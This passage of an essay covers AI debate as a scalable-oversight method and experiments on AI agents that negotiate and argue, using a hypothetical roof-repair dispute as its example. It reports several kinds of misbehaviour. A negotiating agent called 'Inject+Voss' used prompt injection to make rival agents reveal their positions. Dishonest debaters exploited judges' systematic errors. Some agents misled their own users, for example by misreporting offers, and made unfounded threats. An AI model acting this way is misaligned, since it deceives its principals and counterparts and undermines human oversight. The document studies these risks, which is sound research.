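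The comparison is a little unfair to the single adviser, who in this version never has to answer questions. A judge who can question one adviser over many rounds can also settle every problem in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why researchers turned to debate anyway. The questioning method works only if every step has an exact mathematical definition, whereas debate still works when some steps depend on human judgement. Legal reasoning has many such steps, for example deciding whether a notice was clear enough.

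Chen and colleagues then show that part of the result holds with only one adviser. If the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong, the judge can spot-check a few of them instead of hearing from an opponent. This method might suit a bill with hundreds of small items and an allowed margin of error, but it would not suit a claim in which any one of hundreds of judgements could reverse the outcome.

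### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This is a serious gap, because an honest system might need an infeasible amount of computation to expose a lie that took little to produce. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

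In the simplest version, one system writes out its whole chain of reasoning, the other challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument becomes. Another version allows for disagreement among people. A system states how likely a person is to accept a given step, say 75%, and if the opponent objects, a sample of people judge the step. The system wins if the share who accept it is close enough to the stated figure.

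These proofs cover only arguments that people could check in full if they had the time. That includes a great deal of legal work. The 2023 paper's main example is drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but having an expert read every draft would be expensive.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. For a calculation with s steps, the bound is log₂(s) + 3 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. A million-step calculation needs 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed step and three to give its result and two inputs. The judge can read so little only because an opponent has gone through all million steps and pointed to the right one.

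### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out a whole argument takes a lot of work. The halving method avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute, but it can let a dishonest system win, a weakness known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest system says that it is, splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both systems know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would take far too long, so the honest system will probably lose if it must name a false claim.

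Something similar could happen to the roof claim. Suppose the contractor's system supports the $100,000 with a cost model of 3,000 linked entries. The warehouse's gate log shows the crew on site for only half the hours in the model, so the total must be wrong. But the client's system can't tell which entries are inflated. A judge who requires it to identify a specific false entry would side with the contractor.

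Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's role to that of an estimator. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part in turn. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose one part in ten is false and neither system knows which, so the estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to guess and will usually pick a true part, where the estimate is off by ten points. If false parts are equally hard to identify in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

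However, some honest arguments also lose. The honest prover is sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error.

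Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small for legal arguments, because courts combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems right for a claim supported by forty timesheets and a dozen photographs, but it is less convincing for a claim that must pass all of several tests. The contractor may have to show that somebody ordered the extra work, had authority to order it, agreed to pay for it, received notice of the cost and received the work. If each of these five findings has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong 25% of the time, so ρ is 5. The payoff that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover also shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further level of argument.

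The method rejects any argument that has no stable version. In AI training this is cautious, because nobody relies on an answer that failed the test. In a lawsuit, however, rejecting a sound claim lets the client keep $100,000 it owes.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

All these results depend on the judge answering the last small question correctly, or at least making only random mistakes, which repeated questions can average out. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can look for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions when nobody knows which ones. Even if that share is only 1% of ordinary questions, most debates may end in that 1%, because skilled debaters choose which question reaches the judge.

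The post suggests letting the side that attacks a claim overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions. The side defending the claim then wins only if it has an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they fall. It is hard to know how large the share should be, because many questions have no independent right answer to compare with the judge's.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this problem "judge hacking" in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and they propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. They also predict that adding jurors won't help if all the jurors share the same bias. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, larger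 panels of AI jurors built on one model outvoted the correct minority just as reliably as smaller ones.

Using different models for AI jurors may not be enough to make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors built on the same model. By a standard statistical formula, seven jurors whose errors correlate at 0.95 provide about as much independent information as one. The paper also finds that panels of different models do worse than they would if their errors were independent.

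In the roof dispute, the danger is greatest if an AI system drafts the award. A party that rented a similar model could test hundreds of versions of its argument on it and submit the one that worked best. The human arbitrator reviewing the draft would see only that version. Human judges are harder to rehearse against, but they also have known weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments designed to exploit such weaknesses, and judges who explained their verdicts sided with those debaters in 121 of 196 cases.

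### Where the roof claim departs from the theory

Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. In training, a developer can prevent this by having one model play both sides. In the roof dispute, though, each party brings the system it can afford. The 2023 proof shows that an honest contractor doesn't need to match the client's computing power, but does need enough to follow the whole argument, as well as access to the same facts. If the client's site manager approved the extra work in an internal message, a better model won't help the contractor unless the client has to hand over the message.

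In prover-estimator debate, the honest side may need a larger budget than its opponent. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's computation, relative to the prover's, includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of parts in each split. The factor is 64 for two parts and 32,768 for five. Unequal resources are also a problem in human courts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point to American criminal cases, where the prosecution's greater resources distort outcomes.

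**Checkable statements.** Suppose the site manager ordered the extra work in an unrecorded phone call. Irving and colleagues compare such a dispute to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody will reveal the coin. The two systems can argue only about which witness is more believable, and a persuasive system has the most room to mislead in disputes like this. Forged evidence is also a problem for the economic models, and AI makes a convincing invoice or site photograph easier to fake. Legal citations fit the theory's assumptions much better, because either side can look up a court decision in minutes. Two competent AI representatives should therefore catch each other's invented cases.

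Some disputes may have no single right answer. The contractor either did the work or didn't, but "a reasonable price" for it may have no exact value. The proofs for uncertain judgement apply only when the correct procedure would reach one answer more than two-thirds of the time. In the original roof example, both sides thought the contractor had an even chance. If that is because equally careful judges would split evenly, the proofs don't guarantee who wins, and other factors, such as speaking order, may decide the case. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran AI debates on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. If that carries over to disputes about value, the party that files the last brief could have a financial advantage.

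Irving and colleagues note that debaters in their game, unlike opponents in a legal argument, may pick any answer, including the same one, so a system that learns that honesty wins can be honest. An AI representing a client against a contractor has to argue for the client even if the contractor is right. The theorems still suggest that the honest side can win, but they give no reason to expect both sides to be honest. The client can also argue in the alternative: it never ordered the work, or the contractor offered it for free, or the price is too high. The contractor has to defeat all three arguments in court, whereas refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win the debate game.

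**A judge with time to follow.** In theory, a judge can decide a million-step dispute by reading 23 bits, but only because the rules make the parties narrow it down to one step. Court procedure rarely narrows a dispute that far. A judge normally has to consider every argument the parties properly raise, and a client who gains from delay has little reason to help with this. Even a well-run debate may be hard to follow. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who can keep only three statements in mind at a time would make more mistakes in a debate of 100 statements. Construction lawyers in England already have a partial remedy called the Scott schedule, a table where each side comments on every disputed item. On the roof claim, it would let the judge go straight to the entries the client contests, unless the client's system contests them all.

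## Experiments in which AI agents bargain against each other

The contractor and the client may never reach a judge if their AI representatives negotiate first. The representatives have to find a deal and divide the gain from it. In the original roof example, failing to settle loses the whole $40,000 surplus, whereas raising the settlement from $50,000 to $65,000 only moves $15,000 from the client to the contractor. Experiments on bargaining agents often report a price or a profit, and it takes some care to tell whether the total gain or its division has changed.

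### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual in this research because the agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. They spent less than ten minutes telling the model Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the workplace chat program Slack without consulting the employees again. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

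Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and kept secret which one was real. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the assignment was random, differences in what people owned or wanted are unlikely to explain the results.

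For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trades, so if Opus was also better at finding promising deals, the estimates may overstate how well it haggled.

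Those figures concern how the surplus was divided, and there is less evidence about its size. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The three that were not real averaged 199 each, slightly more than the real, all-Opus market, so the totals provide no evidence that weaker agents reduced trade. The number of deals is also a crude measure of surplus. For example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

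People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. With the outcomes of all four markets in front of them, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result, a difference that chance could easily produce. A litigant sees only one settlement, and so would have even less chance of spotting a weak representative.

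The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they spent the company's money on goods with a median price of $12. One asked his agent to be nice because the other traders were his coworkers. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive. Parties to a lawsuit have more at stake and less goodwill toward each other, so they would probably push a stronger agent to take more, but they would also have more reason to check what their agent was doing.

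### When the stronger model wins

Other experiments test more models and use simulated principals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba haggle over cars, electronics and homes. They collected 100 real products and used a random 50 in the main tests. They gave the seller's agent the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget, and every model played both roles against every other model.

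Stronger models generally got better prices. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and gave away the least as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 did badly in both roles. Among six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the larger ones got better terms. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

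The toughest bargainers sometimes earned less than others because they lost profitable sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but closed few deals, and o3 also closed fewer than average. GPT-4.1 made the most money overall, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, by getting good prices and reaching agreement often.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the size of the surplus separately from how it was divided. In their experiment, a supplier and a buyer negotiate how many units to trade and for what total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. The two have ten rounds to agree, and both get nothing if they fail. The study covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models: a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

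One set of matches used OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, and its cheaper GPT-5-mini. When both sides used GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus. The buyer's share rose to 52.3% when only the buyer upgraded to GPT-5.2 and fell to 35.2% when only the seller did. When both upgraded, the buyer got 37.9%, so the buyer's gain disappeared but the seller kept 4.0 of the 6.7 points it gained by upgrading alone. In the New Jersey wage disputes, by comparison, the effects of the two sides' lawyers almost cancelled out.

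The pattern is less consistent across providers. The table, based on Liang and Xu's results, shows the buyer's share of the surplus when the three flagship models bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

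Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got the best terms of the three models as a buyer and the worst as a seller, regardless of its opponent, so a single ranking of strength can't explain the results. When each model bargained against itself, all three also came within two percentage points of the largest possible surplus, so skill at finding good deals doesn't predict which model benefits from them.

Liang and Xu matched flagship models from different providers, and stronger models with weaker ones from the same provider, but never a strong model from one provider with a weak one from another. Their design therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that a provider's bargaining profile can override capability. Zhu and colleagues did match strong and weak models from different providers, and the more capable model usually did better. Together, the two studies suggest that a large difference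 in capability decides who gets the better terms, and that provider and role matter more when the models are similarly capable.

A provider's profile is also not very stable. When Qwen models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's share ranged from 53% for the oldest model to 91% for the flagship. When Liang and Xu replaced written messages with numerical offers alone, the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A law firm that chose its system based on these results might find them out of date at the next release. The tests also did not include Anthropic's models.

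Two other studies found little benefit from better models, but neither really contradicts this. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) concludes that bargaining ability does not improve with better models. It tested four small OpenAI models, each against a copy of itself. In a negotiation over price alone, a model playing itself loses as the buyer whatever it gains as the seller, so these matches cannot show what a better model would gain from a weaker opponent. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, compares agents built on the same model but instructed by different people. It also reports that better models made little difference, which is roughly what one would expect if everyone gets the better model.

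### Finding deals and avoiding bad ones

The agents in Liang and Xu's main tests agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. Flagship models achieved 98.9% of that surplus and baseline models 91.0%. The agents needed about three rounds on average, where perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. Counting the costs of delay set in the agents' instructions, the surplus fell to about two-thirds of the maximum. That figure is probably too low for software that exchanges offers in seconds, unless a human has to approve each offer.

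Some of the deals lost money for one side, although the agents' instructions were to reject such contracts. Baseline models accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6% and flagships never. Most came from two older models that don't reason in writing before they answer, GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third baseline model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, does reason first and accepted them in 2.9%. In 2025 tests by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents similarly exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents sold below cost.

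Buyers accepted losing contracts in 5.1% of negotiations and sellers in 1.4%. Liang and Xu suggest that the seller's calculation is easier because the seller only has to compare the payment with its cost, while the buyer must estimate its average revenue from uncertain demand. A party to a lawsuit is in the buyer's position. To know that $28,000 is a bad settlement, the contractor's agent must work out that going to trial is worth $30,000 on average. Current flagship models should be able to do the arithmetic, but a program that checks it still relies on someone's estimate of the odds at trial.

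A negotiation over price alone leaves little room for trades that benefit both sides. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each side cared about different terms, so a good negotiator would concede those it cared little about in exchange for ones it valued more. The researchers told neither side, one side or both sides what the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

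Each side's score ranged from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract. The two scores added up to 1.096 when neither agent knew the other's priorities and 1.148 when both did, so information increased the surplus a little. But it didn't help the agent that had it. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044.

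The agents' written reasoning helps explain this. Informed agents identified the other side's priorities correctly and early, then offered what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return. Sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred and got almost the same price as sellers who had conceded neither. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. The resulting deals were no more efficient, and between informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. That increase could be chance, because in two runs of what appears to be the same setup, with uninformed agents and no required plan, 13% of talks failed in one and 5% in the other.

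In the roof dispute, the parties could add $15,000 to the surplus by including five years of inspections in the settlement. The car experiment suggests that the contractor's agent might learn that the client wants inspections and offer them cheaply, without raising the settlement price. The two sides together would still be better off, but the contractor might not get its share of the improvement, even though its own agent found it.

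These experiments don't show that AI agents find more surplus than people. *LLM Rationalis?* includes human negotiators but mainly compares prices and tactics. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several leading language models in games with more than two players. The two groups created similar total surplus, though the language models made more cautious offers. Specialised statistical agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but they gained more than either group. If AI agents do lead to more settlements, the most likely reason is that they make it cheap to negotiate at all.

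### What the principal tells the agent

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers were about five percentage points more likely to sell an item, but that difference could be due to chance. They received about $6 more for what they sold, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. With only 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

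*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, tested them in practice rounds and revised them. Each agent then negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. Afterwards, a language model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness about one's own needs).

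Warm agents gained more on average only because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal, they earned fewer points than colder agents, and the joint value of the deal was no higher. Dominant agents reached deals less often but got a larger share when they did. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

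The best results came from instructions that specified more than a tone. The most successful agent overall had to analyse its own goals, set a walk-away point and consider the other side's priorities before making an offer. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% for the value it kept. The agent that claimed the most value, called "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means putting commands in a message so that the model reading it follows them. It got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions and then pressed them for better terms. Its author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

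Opponents rated Inject+Voss among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. This lowered its overall standing because the competition counted those ratings, but a lawsuit between strangers has no such score. If the client's agent could extract the contractor's minimum of $30,000 in this way, it could offer slightly more and keep nearly all of the $40,000 surplus. Some agents reveal such figures without being asked. In Shah and colleagues' tests, three of the four models often disclosed the seller's lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

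Imas and colleagues also found that instructions had large effects. In their experiment, participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent buying or selling a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus based on their agent's share. Differences in the text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation in outcomes. Participants' personal characteristics, which the agents had no information about, explained about 17%. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people bargaining for themselves, and calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

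The apparent conflict with Project Deal probably arises because the studies used different kinds of instructions. Anthropic's participants mentioned a style in a short interview, whereas the writers in the other two studies designed and tested a strategy. Specific prices also seem to matter more than style. In Project Deal, the asking price accounted for most of what aggressive sellers gained. The Opus agent that sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 had started at $60 and attracted several bidders, while the Haiku agent asked $40 and got $35. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, the first price either side proposed predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price.

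Liang and Xu varied another number, how patient each side was supposed to be. When OpenAI's models bargained with each other, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus if the instructions described the seller as impatient and about 26% if they described the buyer as impatient. In the study's analysis, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. But the analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation, and it did not include the models' provider as a factor.

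Liang and Xu point out that a company can give its agent a patience figure that differs from its real cost of waiting. A contractor that badly needs cash could claim to be willing to wait two years. Stated patience had a strong effect in the experiment partly because both agents received both figures as facts. In a real dispute, the client's agent would have to judge whether the contractor was bluffing, and it might be able to do so from the contractor's public accounts.

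A principal can also stay involved during the talks. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models. In some, a simulated user advised one side's agent, answered its questions and had to approve the final deal. That side's payoff was 13.7% higher on average than when the agent had only written instructions. When the user talked with the agent before the talks but gave it nothing useful afterwards, the gain was about half as large.

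Most of the benefit came from getting a larger share. The side with a user gained 36% in a simple sale and 26% in a game about splitting $100, but did not gain significantly in the two games that rewarded trading across several items. Any gain in splitting a fixed sum comes from the other side, so if both principals supervised their agents equally closely, much of the benefit would probably cancel out, and both would still have spent time supervising.

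Agents with a user also gave the other side false information, made unfounded threats or strayed outside the permitted terms about twice as often as agents without one. In 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. This continued even when the user only sent neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and it didn't improve the payoffs. Pan and colleagues used another AI model to identify these behaviours, so the rates depend on its judgement. A client who must approve a settlement should see the original offers, because the agent's summary of them may be wrong.

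### Whether agents use their outside options

In the roof dispute, a party with a strong case should hold out for more, because it would do well at trial. In the most direct test of whether agents do this, Shah and colleagues simulated the sale of a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in an earlier experiment typically settled at $230,000, but two of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000.

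The researchers then varied each side's alternatives and the time pressure on it. When the agents had full information about the house, the typical price between GPT-4o-mini agents stayed at $225,000 in all six situations. Between GPT-4.1-nano agents it was at or near $235,000 in all six, so the seller took almost all the gain from the deal even when it was the weaker party. Between o4-mini agents, the price was $226,300 when the seller had the stronger position and $235,000 when the buyer did, although a stronger buyer should get a lower price.

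These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Liang and Xu set outside options to zero, but they varied each side's patience, which is a rough substitute because being able to wait longer also strengthens a side's position. Their agents responded in the direction theory predicts, but by less. The buyer's share of the surplus should have risen from 13% in the situation that most favoured the seller to 91% in the one that most favoured the buyer, but it rose from 40% to 71%. All nine models pulled the outcome towards an even split.

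If agents respond to legal positions in the same muted way, the party with the weaker position would do better in settlement than the economic models predict. This would reduce the disadvantage of a contractor whose position is weak because it can't afford a long trial, but it would also reward one whose claim is poor. An agent that relies on opening numbers and gives little weight to the likely judgment gives the other side a reason to open with an extreme demand.

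Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents with generous budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although they had been told to pay as little as possible. The agents seem to have treated the budget partly as a target price. A client who sets a limit of $70,000 might therefore pay more than one who sets a limit of $55,000. But an agent with the lower limit would reject a settlement at $60,000, even if that was better for the client than a trial.

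Outside options may also change which style of bargaining works. The advantage of warm agents came from keeping talks going. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the organisers of the large competition, who suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating even if the other is rude. A debtor who can't afford to defend a lawsuit is in that position.

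### From a sale to a settlement

The contractor corresponds to the seller in the experiments, because the client pays it to give up a legal claim. Suppose the two settle between $30,000 and $70,000 and divide the $40,000 surplus as OpenAI's models did in the supply-chain tests. The settlement would be about $56,000 with GPT-5.2 representing the contractor and GPT-5-mini representing the client, and about $49,000 with the models swapped.

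A difference of $7,000 matters, but it is smaller than the $25,000 by which a client with a threefold cost advantage reduced the settlement in the contest model. The comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different assumptions about how unequal the sides are. However, all these bargaining experiments fix what each side gets if the talks fail. In a lawsuit, a better AI system could also improve that outcome for its client, and the experiments don't measure this part of its advantage.

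These experiments may also overstate how often agents would settle. In Liang and Xu's tests, both sides could always gain from a deal, and both knew that failure would leave them with nothing. Parties to a lawsuit have to estimate what a judge will do, and if both are optimistic and a trial is cheap, there may be no settlement that satisfies both, as in Thompson's model. When there is none, agents that faithfully followed their principals' estimates would never agree.

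An agent might instead question its own principal's estimate. A contractor's system that thought the claim had a 50% chance could tell the contractor so and recommend a settlement it would otherwise have refused. The studies above did not test this, because the researchers gave each agent its principal's limits or preferences as facts. An agent too eager to agree could also settle such a case by ignoring the estimate, and both settlements would count as successes in a study that measured only how many cases settled.

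The relationship between the parties in a dispute also differs from that in these experiments. Agents in Project Deal could look for another buyer or seller, and rival bidders helped raise the price of the ruby, but a contractor with a claim against one client has nobody else to sell it to. Most of these experiments also treat each negotiation as a separate event. This suits a single lawsuit better than it suits an insurer with thousands of similar claims, because the insurer can learn from each settlement how claimants' agents respond to a low first offer, while each claimant bargains only once.

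## Experiments in which AI debaters argue before a weaker judge

How much an AI representative can gain before a judge depends on how real judges respond to argument, which neither the contest model nor the debate theorems can establish. Researchers have tested AI debate with both human and AI judges.

### The standard design

Researchers start with a question that has two possible answers, one of which they know to be correct. They assign one answer to each debater, and the debaters argue for a few rounds, often under a word limit. A judge who doesn't know the answer then picks a side. The judge's accuracy is the share of correct picks over many questions, so random guessing would average about 50%.

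The judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. It may have less information, for example because only the debaters can read the story that the question is about. It may also have less ability, as when a small language model judges two large ones.

To find out whether debate helps, researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone or after consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. The consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Debate can therefore look impressive because consultancy is a weak baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

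Consultancy resembles a dispute in which only one side has an advocate, who may be on the wrong side.

### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

Many early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Debates of one or two rounds between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results in 2023, using skilled human debaters who could read the story when the judge could not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models, and judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. Accuracy rose further when the debaters became more persuasive, which the researchers achieved partly by having a model write many versions of an argument and keeping the one that a second model scored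 highest.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the experiments with hidden texts, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Part of the early success therefore probably came from getting evidence to the judge rather than from helping the judge reason.

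The judges' mistakes in the 2023 experiment are consistent with this. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The honest debaters were capable people with the text to support them, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate they had used the evidence poorly, which was the most common problem. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A mistake could have more than one cause.

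A court case is more like the hidden-text experiments, because the judge wasn't on the warehouse roof and learns about it from the parties. But in those experiments both debaters read the same story, while the contractor and the client each start with their own files.

### People as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a test of debate and consultancy with 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as "mirror life". About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily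 be due to chance.

The 507 participants were split across five conditions and, judging by the percentages, only about 92 were in this debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would probably have risen even if everyone had guessed at random the second time. A group of 92 people guessing at random would score 57.6% or better about 9% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that debate moved people away from wrong answers, but weaker evidence that it made them reliable.

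Pooling several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who deliberated in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards. A panel of three arbitrators might therefore benefit from writing down their separate views before they meet.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them assess factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing sources, and the judges could question them. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after 448 debates, compared with 60.0% after 448 consultancies.

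| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, unfamiliar science topics (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| People with mainstream COVID-19 views (Rahman and colleagues) | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| People with sceptical COVID-19 views (Rahman and colleagues) | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same science topics (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

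Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. About half of that gap arose because consultancy made those people less accurate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both in that group and among sceptics. Its lead over consultancy among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

A lone consultant did the most harm when it argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one. In the 140 sessions where this happened, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49% of the time. An opponent gave judges some protection. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

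People may not notice that a lone AI adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for true or false answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. When participants never learned which answers were correct, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Feedback changed these rates to 21% and 67%. In a separate comparison with feedback, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

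Jones and colleagues found little advantage for the truth in itself, and only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. Judges in ordinary civil cases seldom find out which of their past verdicts were factually wrong, so they more closely resemble the participants who received no feedback. This adds to the concern about debt collection suits, in which the creditor's AI may be the only advocate the court hears.

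### AI models as judges

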